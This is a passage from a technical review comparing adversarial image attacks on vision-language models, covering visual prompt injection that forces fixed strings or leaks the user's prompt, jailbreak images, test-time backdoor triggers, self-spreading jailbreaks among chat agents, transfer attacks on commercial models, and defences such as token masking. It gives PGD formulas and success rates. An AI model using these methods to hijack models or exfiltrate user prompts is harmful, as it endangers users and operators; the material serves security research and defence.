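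A patch of random noise left OpenVLA's attention largely stable but raised the average failure rate in simulated tasks from 25% to 47%. The adversarial patch raised it to 100%. A patch can therefore do considerable harm without capturing the model's attention, perhaps by hiding something or adding unfamiliar content. Xu and colleagues also found that the optimised patches looked somewhat like robot arms, and they suspect that the encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance. If they are right, the patch misleads the model partly by resembling an arm.

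*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tried to undo the patch's effect inside the model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into simpler features, and found a feature that switched on and off with the patch. A simple detector using the average of all token activations in an early layer caught 82–85% of the patched steps, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean ones. The patch had therefore changed the model's average activation over the whole input.

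Suppressing the feature helped only a little. On the VLA π0.5, task success was 54% without an attack and 26% when the patch appeared ten times in an episode. Suppression raised success under attack to 32%. Suppression guided by perfect knowledge of when the patch was present reached only 29%, so differences of a few points may be chance. That one feature evidently does not account for most of the damage.

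### Global noise can redirect attention too

Fu and colleagues published attention maps that compare the two kinds of attack under unequal conditions. Noise over the whole image barely changed DeiT-S's attention, while their one-cell attack changed it strongly. The whole-image noise was limited to 0.003, less than one level of an 8-bit image, whereas the cell's pixels could take any value. The one-cell attack was also the only one optimized to increase attention to the attacked cell.

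In a more recent VLM, global noise did change attention. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) used PGD to make InternVL-2.5 answer with a fixed sentence. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which weigh the tokens separately. As the attack progressed, a few heads in the middle layers gave more weight to the image and less to the user's question, while the other heads hardly changed. When Wang and colleagues asked new questions about the same image, the attack kept working when this shift in attention persisted and failed when it didn't.

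A new attack optimized explicitly for the attention pattern. Attack success on unrelated questions rose from 3.5% to 96% on InternVL-2.5 and from 1.6% to 66% on Qwen2.5-VL. The new attack also adjusted its step size over time, so attention may not account for the whole gain.

Global noise can steer attention towards a single token. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) describes an attack that changes the image within a fixed limit so that later tokens attend heavily to one "attention sink", a token that receives far more attention than the rest. The model then describes things that are not in the picture. Sinks also occur without an attack. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), VLMs seem to learn to use a small set of image tokens as sinks, and these tokens are nearly identical from one picture to the next. An attacker may therefore find that the model already has a few influential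 tokens.

### Masking a few tokens

The best evidence that a dense perturbation can depend on a few tokens comes from work on visual prompt injection, in which an image makes a VLM produce text the attacker chose. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took an image, made with the method of *Image Hijacks* and a global budget of 32 levels, that made Qwen2-VL output a specific string whatever the user asked. They passed the image through the encoder, slid a short window along the whole sequence of image tokens, and replaced the tokens inside it with zeros, recording the attack's success rate at each position.

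The attack still worked almost as well at most positions, but its success dropped sharply at a few narrow intervals. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also ran the test on a 100-pixel patch and on a jailbreak image with a budget of 64 levels. One would expect a patch to rely on few tokens, but the global perturbation had changed pixels across the whole image.

The test shows that some tokens are necessary for the attack, but not that they are sufficient. Zhang, Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the critical tokens as an independent group that can sustain the attack in full. To establish this, they would have to remove all the other tokens at once and check whether the attack still worked. The test removes only one short window at a time, so it cannot rule out that the other tokens compensate for each other's removal.

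Noise from all over the picture can contribute to a single critical token, because the encoder's attention mixes information between cells before the tokens reach the language model. An attack can therefore change pixels across the whole image but have only a local effect on the tokens. A patch that captures attention changes few pixels but affects tokens throughout the image.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues turned the finding into a defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM). It runs the model up to its first output token and takes the vector h₁ from the last hidden layer. For each image token eⱼ, it then computes how strongly a small change in the token would alter the length of h₁:

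sⱼ = ‖ ∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖ ‖

GTM sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model answers from the rest. This takes one forward and one backward pass. In tests, the average response time rose from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

Using the probability of the first output token instead of GTM's score works badly when the attacker's text starts with the same word as the normal answer, because the gradient then mostly reflects ordinary language use. In such cases, the attack still succeeded 31% of the time after masking by probability and 25% of the time after masking by GTM's score. When the first words differed, both scores cut the success rate to 0.9%.

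Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested GTM on global perturbations, patches in a fixed position, and patches whose position could vary. One attack was meant to make the model output a specific string, and the other a command that would leak the user's question.

| Constraint | Specific string: no defence → GTM | Leak: no defence → GTM |
|---|---|---|
| Global, 16 levels | 100% → 2.7% | 67% → 0% |
| Global, 32 levels | 100% → 0.9% | 100% → 0% |
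| Global, 64 levels | 100% → 5.5% | 100% → 0% |
| Global, no limit | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels | 100% → 0% | 97% → 0% |
| Moving patch, 320 pixels | 48% → 14% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving patch, 400 pixels | 9% → 2.7% | 42% → 1.8% |

GTM stopped global noise and fixed patches about equally well, which suggests that both depended on a small number of tokens. The results for moving patches are weaker evidence, because these patches had little effect even without a defence, and the larger one was worse than the smaller one at producing the string. The 320-pixel patch also kept more than a quarter of its original success under GTM.

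The defence also worked on Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.5, where it cut the average success of a second global attack, with five different goals, from at least 90% to under 2%. Masking image tokens cannot remove the part of an attack that is in the text, and the defence did less well against three jailbreak methods that alter both the image and the prompt, leaving success rates between 10% and 25%.

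Attackers who know about GTM can partly get around it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues built attacks that either avoided relying on the highest-scoring tokens or took the masking into account during the search. The better of these raised jailbreak success under GTM from 0.9% to 19% with a budget of 32 levels, and from zero to 32% with 64 levels. Ordinary attacks therefore probably don't need to rely on a few tokens, since attackers can find perturbations that still work when those tokens are masked. A larger budget appears to make such perturbations easier to find.

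Normal answers also depend on some of the masked tokens. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report in their appendix that GTM lowered Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of VLM abilities, from 62.3 to 56.8, although they write that it causes "virtually no performance degradation". On a test of tiny details in large images, accuracy fell from 68% to 62%.

They also give a proof that GTM's scores rank the tokens in nearly the same order as their effect on the attacker's full text. The proof assumes that the attack moves the image tokens only slightly, that the model responds almost linearly, and that the direction in which h₁ must move to produce the rest of the text is parallel to h₁ itself. The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which makes the two rankings agree almost automatically. A strong patch or an unlimited global budget may well violate the first two, so for those attacks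 the support for GTM comes from the experiments.

The sliding-window tests all used Qwen2-VL, and other model families may behave differently. *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) altered image tokens directly instead of changing pixels. Choosing the tokens by optimisation did more damage than choosing them at random, which fits the idea of critical tokens. But several of the attacks that severely degraded Qwen2.5-VL did much less harm to InternVL3.5.

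## With full access to the model, how much does each achieve?

An attacker with the model's weights can exceed a 90% success rate with either kind of perturbation. For one picture chosen in advance, global noise that changes each pixel value by up to four levels can be enough, and a patch must cover roughly 7% of the image to match it. When a single perturbation must work on many pictures, patches and borders have mostly done better than global noise, even when the noise was much stronger.

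### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks use some version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations. The first is a small step that makes the attacker's goal more likely, and the second is a correction that brings the image back within the limits. To steer a VLM towards a target text made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the attacker measures how unlikely the model finds that text:

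```
L = − [ log P(y₁ | image, prompt) + log P(y₂ | image, prompt, y₁) + … ]
```

Each term takes the earlier target tokens as given, whether or not the model would have written them, so one pass through the model scores the whole text. The gradient of L then gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to make the target more likely.

The two kinds of perturbation differ only in how the attacker enforces the constraint:

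```
global:   δ ← clip( δ − η · sign(∇L),  −ε, ε )
patch:    p ← clip( p − η · m ⊙ sign(∇L),  0, 1 )
```

The step size η sets how far each value moves, and "sign" keeps only the direction of the gradient. "Clip" moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of that range. This projection gives the method its name. In the global attack, the ε budget sets the range, and a second clip keeps x + δ between 0 and 1. In the patch attack, the mask m cancels every update outside the chosen region, and the clip only keeps the colours valid.

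An attacker can limit the ℓ2 distance instead of the largest change. The projection then shrinks all of δ by the same factor until it is within the limit, which allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image changes little.

To make a universal perturbation, the attacker sums L over many prompts, many images or both, and uses the gradient of that sum to update a single δ or p.

PGD does not try every permitted perturbation, so one that works may exist even when PGD's success rate is 0%.

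### One picture, any prompt

*Image Hijacks* gives the most direct comparison because it tested noise and patches on the same model with the same goals. Bailey and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA that combines CLIP's image encoder with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. They optimised each image over many prompts so that it would work on new ones, then tested it on held-out prompts.

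Bailey and colleagues set three main goals. In the first, LLaVA had to output an exact string containing a link. In the second, the context leak, it had to output a command that would email the user's own prompt to the attacker. The prompts for these two goals came from a set of 52,000 general instructions. For the third goal, a jailbreak, they used a separate set of harmful requests and judged the answers to 100 of them by hand. The pixel shares below assume CLIP's input size of 224 × 224, which fits the percentages they give.

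| Constraint | Share of pixels | Fixed string | Context leak | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Global, 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Global, 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Global, 16/255 | 100% | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Global, 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels | 7.2% | 95% | 4% | not tested |
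| Fixed patch, 80 pixels | 12.8% | 100% | 79% | not tested |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels | 19.9% | 100% | 92% | not tested |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels | 28.7% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels | 51.0% | 98% | 0% | not tested |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels | 79.7% | 99% | 36% | not tested |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |

For the fixed string, both kinds of perturbation have a sharp threshold. Doubling the noise from 2/255 to 4/255 raised the success rate from 0% to 94%, and widening the fixed patch from 40 to 60 pixels raised it from 0% to 95%. By the linear estimate, a 40-pixel patch, about 3% of the image, should match noise at 4/255, but on LLaVA only the noise worked. The 60-pixel patch that did match it covered 2.3 times the estimated area, though a patch between 40 and 60 pixels wide might also have been enough. The estimate was therefore of the right order of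 magnitude but underestimated the patch size needed, which fits the diminishing returns that Fu and colleagues found when they strengthened a change within one cell.

The context leak is harder because LLaVA must still read the user's prompt and copy it into the right place in its output, so the perturbation can't simply override the prompt. Noise at 4/255 still succeeded 80% of the time, but the 60-pixel patch's success rate dropped to 4%. A fixed patch needed 80 pixels to match the noise, about four times the estimated area.

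Part of that shift may come from the search rather than the patch. Bailey and colleagues used a step size for the leak patches that was a tenth of the one for the string patches, but kept the step size for noise the same. Luck also plays a part. The leak rate was seven points lower under the 8/255 limit than under the 4/255 limit, even though any noise that satisfies the smaller limit also satisfies the larger one.

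A patch placed at random positions had to cover about half the image before it could produce the string, and a patch that large has little room to move. A 160-pixel patch can shift by only 64 pixels inside a 224-pixel image, so it always covers the central 96 × 96 square, whereas the 120-pixel patch, which failed, always covers only the central 16 × 16. A moving patch also lines up with the encoder's grid of cells in many different ways, and in older vision transformers a one-pixel shift was enough to disable some patches. The optimised moving patches contained recognisable text and objects, which suggests that they relied on content the encoder can pick up anywhere in the image.

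Bailey and colleagues did not try patches for jailbreaks because they reasoned that a user who jailbreaks his own assistant controls the whole image. Their jailbreak results still show how the perturbation budget affects success. An unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower succeeded 4% of the time, noise at 8/255 raised that to 92%, and removing the limit lowered it to 64%. They suspect that the unlimited image overfitted, making the model reproduce the agreeable opening line used in training without going on to answer the request.

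A fourth goal needed far more noise. Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA behave as if it had read an instruction to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained the image to make LLaVA give the same word probabilities as it does when the instruction is in the prompt, then asked 20 questions, such as which river runs beside the tower. Noise at 4/255 never worked. Success was 10% at 16/255, 40% at 32/255 and 70% at 64/255, and it reached 85% with no limit on the noise. The ε at which a model becomes vulnerable therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

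The same team also ran a leading text attack of the time, which appends 32 optimised tokens to the user's message. It produced the exact string in 13.5% of cases and never achieved the leak, but it succeeded in 82% of jailbreaks, more than image noise at 4/255. The team also made one image to attack both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another VLM, by adding the two models' losses. That image produced the string on 99.8% of prompts for LLaVA and 81% for InstructBLIP.

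Borders and global noise performed almost equally well in a very different test. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated groups of chat agents built on LLaVA-1.5, each with its own album of pictures. In every round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its album, asked a question about it and passed on a copy. The attacker planted a single altered picture in one album. For that picture to spread, the agent's search tool had to select it, and it had to make both agents write a preset harmful text, word for word, whatever they had been discussing.

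With 256 agents and varied conversations, these were the shares that had written the text at least once by round 16:

| Perturbation | Agents affected by round 16 |
|---|---|
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 89% |
| Border, 8 pixels wide | 92% |
| Global, 8/255 | 89% |
| Global, 16/255 | 88% |

These differences are too small to rank the two forms. A second table in the same paper gives 86% for the 6-pixel border and 94% for noise at 16/255, apparently in the same setting. The measure also seems to have an upper limit. In less varied conversations, all four perturbations reached exactly 93.75%, presumably because random pairing limits how fast even a perfectly reliable picture can spread.

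Gu and colleagues report that some attacks failed in varied conversations at smaller budgets, when the border was thinner than six pixels or ε was below 8/255. In the cases they examined, the image kept spreading between albums but no longer triggered the exact text. The agents often wrote something close to it, which the strict criterion counted as a failure.

### Newer open models

Global noise at 4/255 also works on open VLMs released after the LLaVA of *Image Hijacks*. In 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL with a method called VMA, described in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*. They developed it after plain PGD failed to make LLaVA write chosen texts for random pairs of prompts and pictures. They blame the failure partly on clipping, which abruptly interrupts the search whenever a value reaches its limit.

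VMA replaces the clip with a smooth formula. For each pixel value, let lo and hi be the lowest and highest values that the budget permits:

x′ = lo + σ(z) · (hi − lo)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the attacker can adjust z freely and x′ will stay within the limits. VMA also averages the gradient over past steps to smooth it. On Phi-3, a version with neither change succeeded 71% of the time and took 104 steps on average, while the full method succeeded 96% of the time and took 26. The formula would work equally well for a patch, with lo = 0 and hi = 1 inside the mask, but Wang and colleagues tested only global noise.

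Plain PGD is stronger than Wang and colleagues' results on LLaVA suggest. It did fairly well on Phi-3, and Bailey and colleagues reached 94% or more with it on LLaVA. Much depends on the settings. When Wang and colleagues varied only VMA's step size, success on Phi-3 ranged from 10% to 91%. A careless search can therefore make a vulnerable model look safe, or make one kind of perturbation look weaker than another.

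The table gives their results for three goals. GPT-4o judged whether each output met the criterion for its goal.

| Model | Jailbreak, clean image | Jailbreak, 4/255 | Forced refusal, 4/255 | Nonsense output, 4/255 | Nonsense output, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 43% | 97% | 94% | 87% | 99% |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.7% | 99% | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| Phi-3 | 0.6% | 99.8% | 97% | 78% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.6% | 88% | 88% | 84% | 99% |

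A forced refusal makes the model turn down a harmless question. The nonsense attack makes it output a random sequence of tokens, which Wang and colleagues present as a way for artists to stop VLMs from describing their work. Random text was the harder target at 4/255 on every model, and it gained the most from a larger perturbation budget.

The paper's best-known result is that VMA can make a model output whole sentences chosen by the attacker. Across five prompts, ten pictures and ten target texts, its average success rate was between 89% and 94% on each model. Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL have identical scores on four of the five prompts in the published table, which may be a copying error. Wang and colleagues note that the attack gets harder as the target text gets longer.

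VMA had an easier task than *Image Hijacks* in one respect, because it optimised each picture for one prompt rather than many. Some of its pictures also worked on related questions, but the experiments in *Attention Hijacking* showed that it is harder to maintain an effect on unrelated ones.

For patches, the closest newer evidence comes from the undefended runs of Zhang, Ma and colleagues on Qwen2-VL. When they switched from the fixed string to the harder goal, the context leak, the 80-pixel fixed patch kept almost all of its success, while noise at 16/255 lost a third. This is the reverse of what happened on LLaVA. Qwen2-VL accepts images of many sizes, so the shares of the picture given for LLaVA do not apply to their patch widths.

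### One perturbation for many pictures

Sometimes the attacker can't know which picture the model will receive, for example when tampering with a robot's camera rather than an image file. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) made universal perturbations for this case in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their attack, AnyDoor, aims to make the model output a preset sentence when the user's question contains a hidden trigger word, and answer as usual otherwise. The attacker therefore minimises the sum of two losses, one for each situation.

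Lu and colleagues optimised each perturbation on 40 or 80 picture-question pairs, then tested it on 200 others. They compared noise over the whole picture, four square patches in the corners, and a border. For the patches and the border, a mask removed the gradient everywhere else in the picture. The main target was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and the results below count an attack as successful only if the model's output exactly matched the preset sentence. Of the three datasets, VQAv2 and SVIT contain real photographs, and the third contains pictures generated with DALL-E.

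| Perturbation | Share of pixels | VQAv2, 40 / 80 pairs | SVIT, 40 / 80 pairs | DALL-E, 40 / 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 32/255 | 100% | 52.5% / 57.5% | 61.5% / 45% | 72.5% / 86.5% |
| Global, 48/255 | 100% | 56.5% / 84% | 77.5% / 80% | 90.5% / 96% |
| Corners, 32 pixels | 3.6% | 3% / 50.5% | 65% / 88.5% | 85% / 85% |
| Corners, 48 pixels | 8.2% | 87.5% / 87.5% | 96% / 70% | 95% / 79.5% |
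| Border, 6 pixels | 7.0% | 89.5% / 88.5% | 95% / 90% | 95.5% / 100% |
| Border, 8 pixels | 9.3% | 87% / 92% | 95% / 72.5% | 96.5% / 88.5% |

The pixel shares in the table are calculated for images of 336 × 336 pixels. The example commands in sail-sg's *AnyDoor*, the public code for the attack, set this size for the DALL-E pictures, but it is an assumption for the other two sets. At this size, four 48-pixel corners contain 9,216 of the 112,896 pixels, and a 6-pixel border contains 7,920.

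On 40 pairs from VQAv2, a border covering 7% of the picture succeeded far more often than noise at 48/255. By the linear estimate, that noise should equal a patch covering 38% of the picture. *Image Hijacks* had found that a patch needed more area than the estimate, but here a border with about a fifth of the estimated area outperformed the noise. Increasing the noise to 64/255 raised its success rate only to 77%, still below the border's.

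The noise also disturbed normal answers more than the corners or border did. Lu and colleagues compared answers to questions without the trigger with the original answers, using BLEU, which measures overlap in short phrases and scores identical text at 100. The noise at 48/255 scored 30, while the 48-pixel corners and the 6-pixel border both scored 45. The 32-pixel corners scored 60, probably because they had little effect of any kind.

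On VQAv2, increasing the training set from 40 to 80 pairs narrowed the gap. The success rate of the noise at 48/255 rose from 56.5% to 84%, within five points of the 6-pixel border, and that of the 32-pixel corners rose from near zero to 50.5%. A perturbation made from only 40 pairs may fit those pictures too closely, and global noise seems more prone to this. But more pairs didn't always help. On SVIT, doubling the number cut the success rate of the 48-pixel corners from 96% to 70%, below that of the noise. Given this inconsistency, a difference of ten or fifteen points between two cells of the table deserves little weight.

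Model size affected the noise much more than the local perturbations. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of noise at 48/255 fell to 45%, while the 48-pixel corners and the 6-pixel border stayed within a percentage point of their earlier results. The border's success also depended on the target. When the target was a command in computer code instead of a sentence, the 6-pixel border succeeded 46.5% of the time on VQAv2 and never on the other two datasets. Lu and colleagues think that 500 optimisation steps were too few for such a target.

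Patches outperformed global perturbations by a wider margin in attacks on CLIP. In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 photographs to make universal perturbations for an untargeted attack, meant to stop CLIP from matching photographs and captions.

Their search builds on the geometry of a linear classifier. If the sign of f(x) = w · x + b decides between two classes, the shortest change that brings x to the boundary is

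r = − f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

In CLIP, the caption vectors replace the weights w. For each photograph, the attack looks for a small change that ranks ten wrong captions above all the right ones. It adds these changes into one perturbation and clips the total to the permitted range. A similar procedure starts from the captions and pushes the right photographs down the ranking.

Zheng and colleagues placed a 38 × 38 pixel patch, about 3% of the picture, in the bottom right corner. For comparison, they ran the same search with global noise. On the 0–255 scale, they limited either the largest change to 10 levels or the ℓ2 distance to 2,000 (about 5 levels per value). The figures below are the share of new photographs for which CLIP still ranked a correct caption first, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

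| CLIP encoder | No attack | Patch | Noise, at most 10 levels | Noise, ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| ViT-B/32 | 79% | 1% | 41% | 14% |
| ViT-L/14 | 85% | 0% | 42% | 25% |

The linear estimate equates noise of 10 levels with a patch covering about 8% of the image, but the patch outperformed the noise with well under half that area. It also worked on other tasks without further optimisation, cutting the three encoders' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 57–70% to at most 2.5%.

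However, the patch had the larger budget in ℓ2 distance. If it changed the values beneath it by a root-mean-square of 77 levels, as in the earlier worked example, its ℓ2 distance would be about 5,000, two and a half times the limit on the noise. The same caution applies to the results on BEiT-3, a larger model. A correct caption ranked first for 0.2% of photographs with a 3% patch, compared with 18% with global noise. But BEiT-3 takes bigger images, so the unchanged ℓ2 limit of 2,000 allowed noise of only about 3 levels per value.

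Whether a patch or global noise does more damage can depend on the search method. Zheng and colleagues also tested a patch from AdvCLIP, an earlier attack, with the same size and position as their own. When CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, it succeeded for 18–26% of captions with the AdvCLIP patch, 8–13% with Zheng and colleagues' noise of at most 10 levels, and no more than 3% with their own patch.

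### Why the studies disagree

The size of the budgets explains some of the disagreement. Each study picked its own noise levels and patch sizes, and none of them matched the two by how visible they are. The linear estimate at least puts the pairs on a common scale:

| Comparison | Noise | Area that should equal it | Area used | Result, noise against local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, fixed string | 4/255 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 94% against 95% |
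| Bailey and colleagues, context leak | 4/255 | 3.1% | 12.8% | 80% against 79% |
| Lu and colleagues, border, VQAv2, 40 pairs | 48/255 | 38% | 7.0% | 56.5% against 89.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 10/255 | 7.8% | 2.9% | 39% against 0% of captions still right |

The first two comparisons used a perturbation for one picture, and the last two used one for many pictures. This difference probably matters most. An attacker who knows the picture can tailor the noise to its gradients, so that tiny changes add up. Noise for an unknown picture has to work on whatever is there. In a real VLM the useful directions change from one picture to the next, so noise that helps on one may do little on another. This would not be a problem in a linear model, where δ adds the same amount to the score of every picture.

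This problem affects a patch less because the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. The cells it fills completely start out the same in every picture, and only their surroundings differ. A border has the same advantage along its whole length.

Zheng and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that universal noise pushes some pixel values beyond pure black or white, and clipping these back leaves each picture with a slightly different version of the noise. With a budget of 10 levels, clipping can affect only values within 10 levels of either end, so its effect seems too small to explain the gap on CLIP. It could matter more for AnyDoor, where the noise reached 48 levels and more.

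The goals also differed. Zheng and colleagues only had to spoil a match, which a conspicuous foreign object may do fairly easily. The attacks in AnyDoor and *Image Hijacks* had to produce exact text, and AnyDoor's also had to leave the model's behaviour normal whenever the trigger was absent. None of these studies held the model, goal and budget fixed while changing only the number of images the perturbation had to work on, so the advantage of patches for universal attacks remains an inference from experiments that differ in several ways.

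## Which perturbations transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who cannot inspect a VLM can still make it describe the wrong picture by developing the perturbation on other models. A leading transfer attack of 2026 succeeded in 60% to 98% of attempts on six recent commercial models, though under a lenient definition of success. Transfer attacks need much stronger noise than attacks with full access. Almost all the evidence below is about global perturbations.

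### Matching embeddings

Most targeted transfer attacks try to change what the picture appears to show. The attacker chooses a target, either another picture or a caption, and perturbs the original image until several surrogate encoders give it nearly the same embedding (the vector that summarises an image or text) as the target. With f₁ to f_S for the surrogates, the attacker solves

```
maximise   (1/S) · Σ cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(target) )     with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε
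```

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attacker then sends the image to the hidden model and hopes that the model's encoder has the same weakness.

To a linear approximation, a small perturbation δ changes the hidden model's objective by about g_hidden · δ, where g_hidden is a gradient the attacker cannot compute. If δ follows the surrogate's gradient instead, the attack transfers to the hidden model only when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions.

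In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied why the gradients differ. They made untargeted perturbations for CLIP starting from real photographs, random noise or the average of all the pictures in a dataset, then added each one to real photographs. On ALBEF and TCL, which combine images and text differently from CLIP, the perturbations made without a real photograph lost more of their strength. They kept more of it on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of the gradient reflects quirks of the surrogate and related models rather than the content of the picture.

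Their attack tries to remove that part. It computes a reference gradient r using a perturbation made on a nearly meaningless image, and subtracts from the main gradient g whatever points along r:

g′ = g − max(0, g · r) · r / ‖r‖²

Transfer is also harder when the VLM writes text. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits transfer into two conditions. The perturbation must change the output of the hidden model's encoder, and this change must then survive the connector and the language model and alter the answer.

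Zhang, Bai and colleagues also found that the parts of a picture that matter most vary from model to model. For each pair of models, they took the 20% of cells that each model weighted most and divided the number of cells in both sets by the number in either set. Two random selections would score about 0.11. SigLIP scored 0.16 and 0.10 against two CLIP encoders, and LLaVA scored 0.11 against the larger of them, even though LLaVA gets its image tokens from a CLIP encoder. A map of the regions that best match a caption scored higher against LLaVA, at 0.22.

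They therefore built an attack that puts more noise on these caption-related regions and less on the background. Because its ε is an average over the image, individual pixels can exceed it, and its budgets are not directly comparable with those of the attacks below.

### Why the attacks use random crops

Attacks that match whole images work poorly on current commercial models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which introduced M-Attack-V2, also tested older attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. AttackVLM (Zhao et al., 2023) succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. SSA-CWA, which uses several surrogate models, succeeded 11% to 17% of the time.

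M-Attack, from 2025, reached 40%, 40% and 85% on the same three models. At every step it takes one random crop from the original picture and one from the target picture, compares their embeddings on several CLIP encoders, and updates only the pixels inside the original's crop. The perturbation therefore has to resemble the target at many positions and scales. This probably helps because the attacker doesn't know how the hidden model will resize the picture or cut it into cells.

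FOA-Attack matches individual image tokens as well as the embedding of the whole crop. It reached 44%, 45% and 87%, about the same as M-Attack. AnyAttack also matches images with images but relies on a long pretraining stage, and it reached 28%, 19% and 31%.

Papers often call M-Attack and FOA-Attack localised. Each update is local, but the crops move around and the finished perturbation spans the picture. The published distances are enough to check this. If a share s of the pixel values changes, the average change over the whole image can be at most √s times the root-mean-square change, so

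s ≥ (mean |δ| / root-mean-square δ)²

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 0.0317 and 0.0372 for M-Attack, which imply that the attack changed at least about 73% of the values. FOA-Attack's figures imply the same share. Both attacks are global perturbations, so their success is not evidence that patches transfer.

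Random crops also make the search unstable. The M-Attack-V2 paper found the gradients from two successive crops had almost no similarity, even where the crops overlapped. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each cell of the model's grid, and this alters attention between all the tokens. ResNet-50, which has no such grid, kept a stable gradient pattern when crops overlapped heavily.

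M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from K = 10 crops at every step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean gradient, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K

Using more crops shrinks the first term but leaves the correlated part. M-Attack-V2 also replaces the drastic target crops with mild changes to the target picture and two similar pictures, and carries over gradients from earlier steps. With 100 steps, it did better than M-Attack with 500 steps on all six commercial models.

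### SAGA

Kwak and colleagues' Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack (SAGA) uses a model's attention to guide the choice of location instead of choosing at random. The attacker first has an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, describe the original picture, and records how much attention each cell receives from the words of the description. The attack then runs in ten stages. Stage 1 draws its regions from the 10% of cells with the most attention, stage 2 from the top 20%, and so on up to the whole picture in stage 10.

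Each stage normally has three regions, and each region gets 10 of the 300 steps. Within a region, SAGA takes random crops and moves their embeddings in three CLIP surrogates towards that of a target caption. The budget is 16/255 throughout. Because the regions widen from stage to stage, SAGA also changes most of the picture, at least about 66% of the pixel values by the calculation above.

The order rests on a property of attention. Suppose a region holds a share m of the attention and loses an amount Δ of it under attack. If the match scores elsewhere stay the same, every other cell's weight grows by the same factor:

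new weight = old weight × (1 + Δ/(1 − m))

Among the other cells, those that already had the most attention therefore gain the most, which makes them the natural next target. In a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended tenth of the cells lost half its attention, and the formula predicts that attention should then rise by about 32% everywhere else. Measured attention rose by more than that in the next tenth (43%) and by less in the remaining cells (27%).

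Kwak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of images and target captions on fourteen models. A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, rated how well each model's description matched the target caption, and a score above 0.5 counted as success.

| Target model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6% | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 9% | 8% | 12% |
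| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 36% | 35% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 22% | 25% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 31% | 35% | 43% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7% | 44% | 45% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7% | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 41% | 42% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 40% | 43% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 7% | 52% | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 7% | 57% | 62% | 63% |
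| Qwen3.8 27B | 7% | 42% | 42% | 47% |

SAGA was the most effective attack on every model, but it beat the next best attack by anywhere from 1 to 14 points. Results varied far more between models than between attacks. Having open weights didn't make a model easier to attack in this test, since Gemma 3 4B resisted better than every commercial model except GPT-5.6 Luna.

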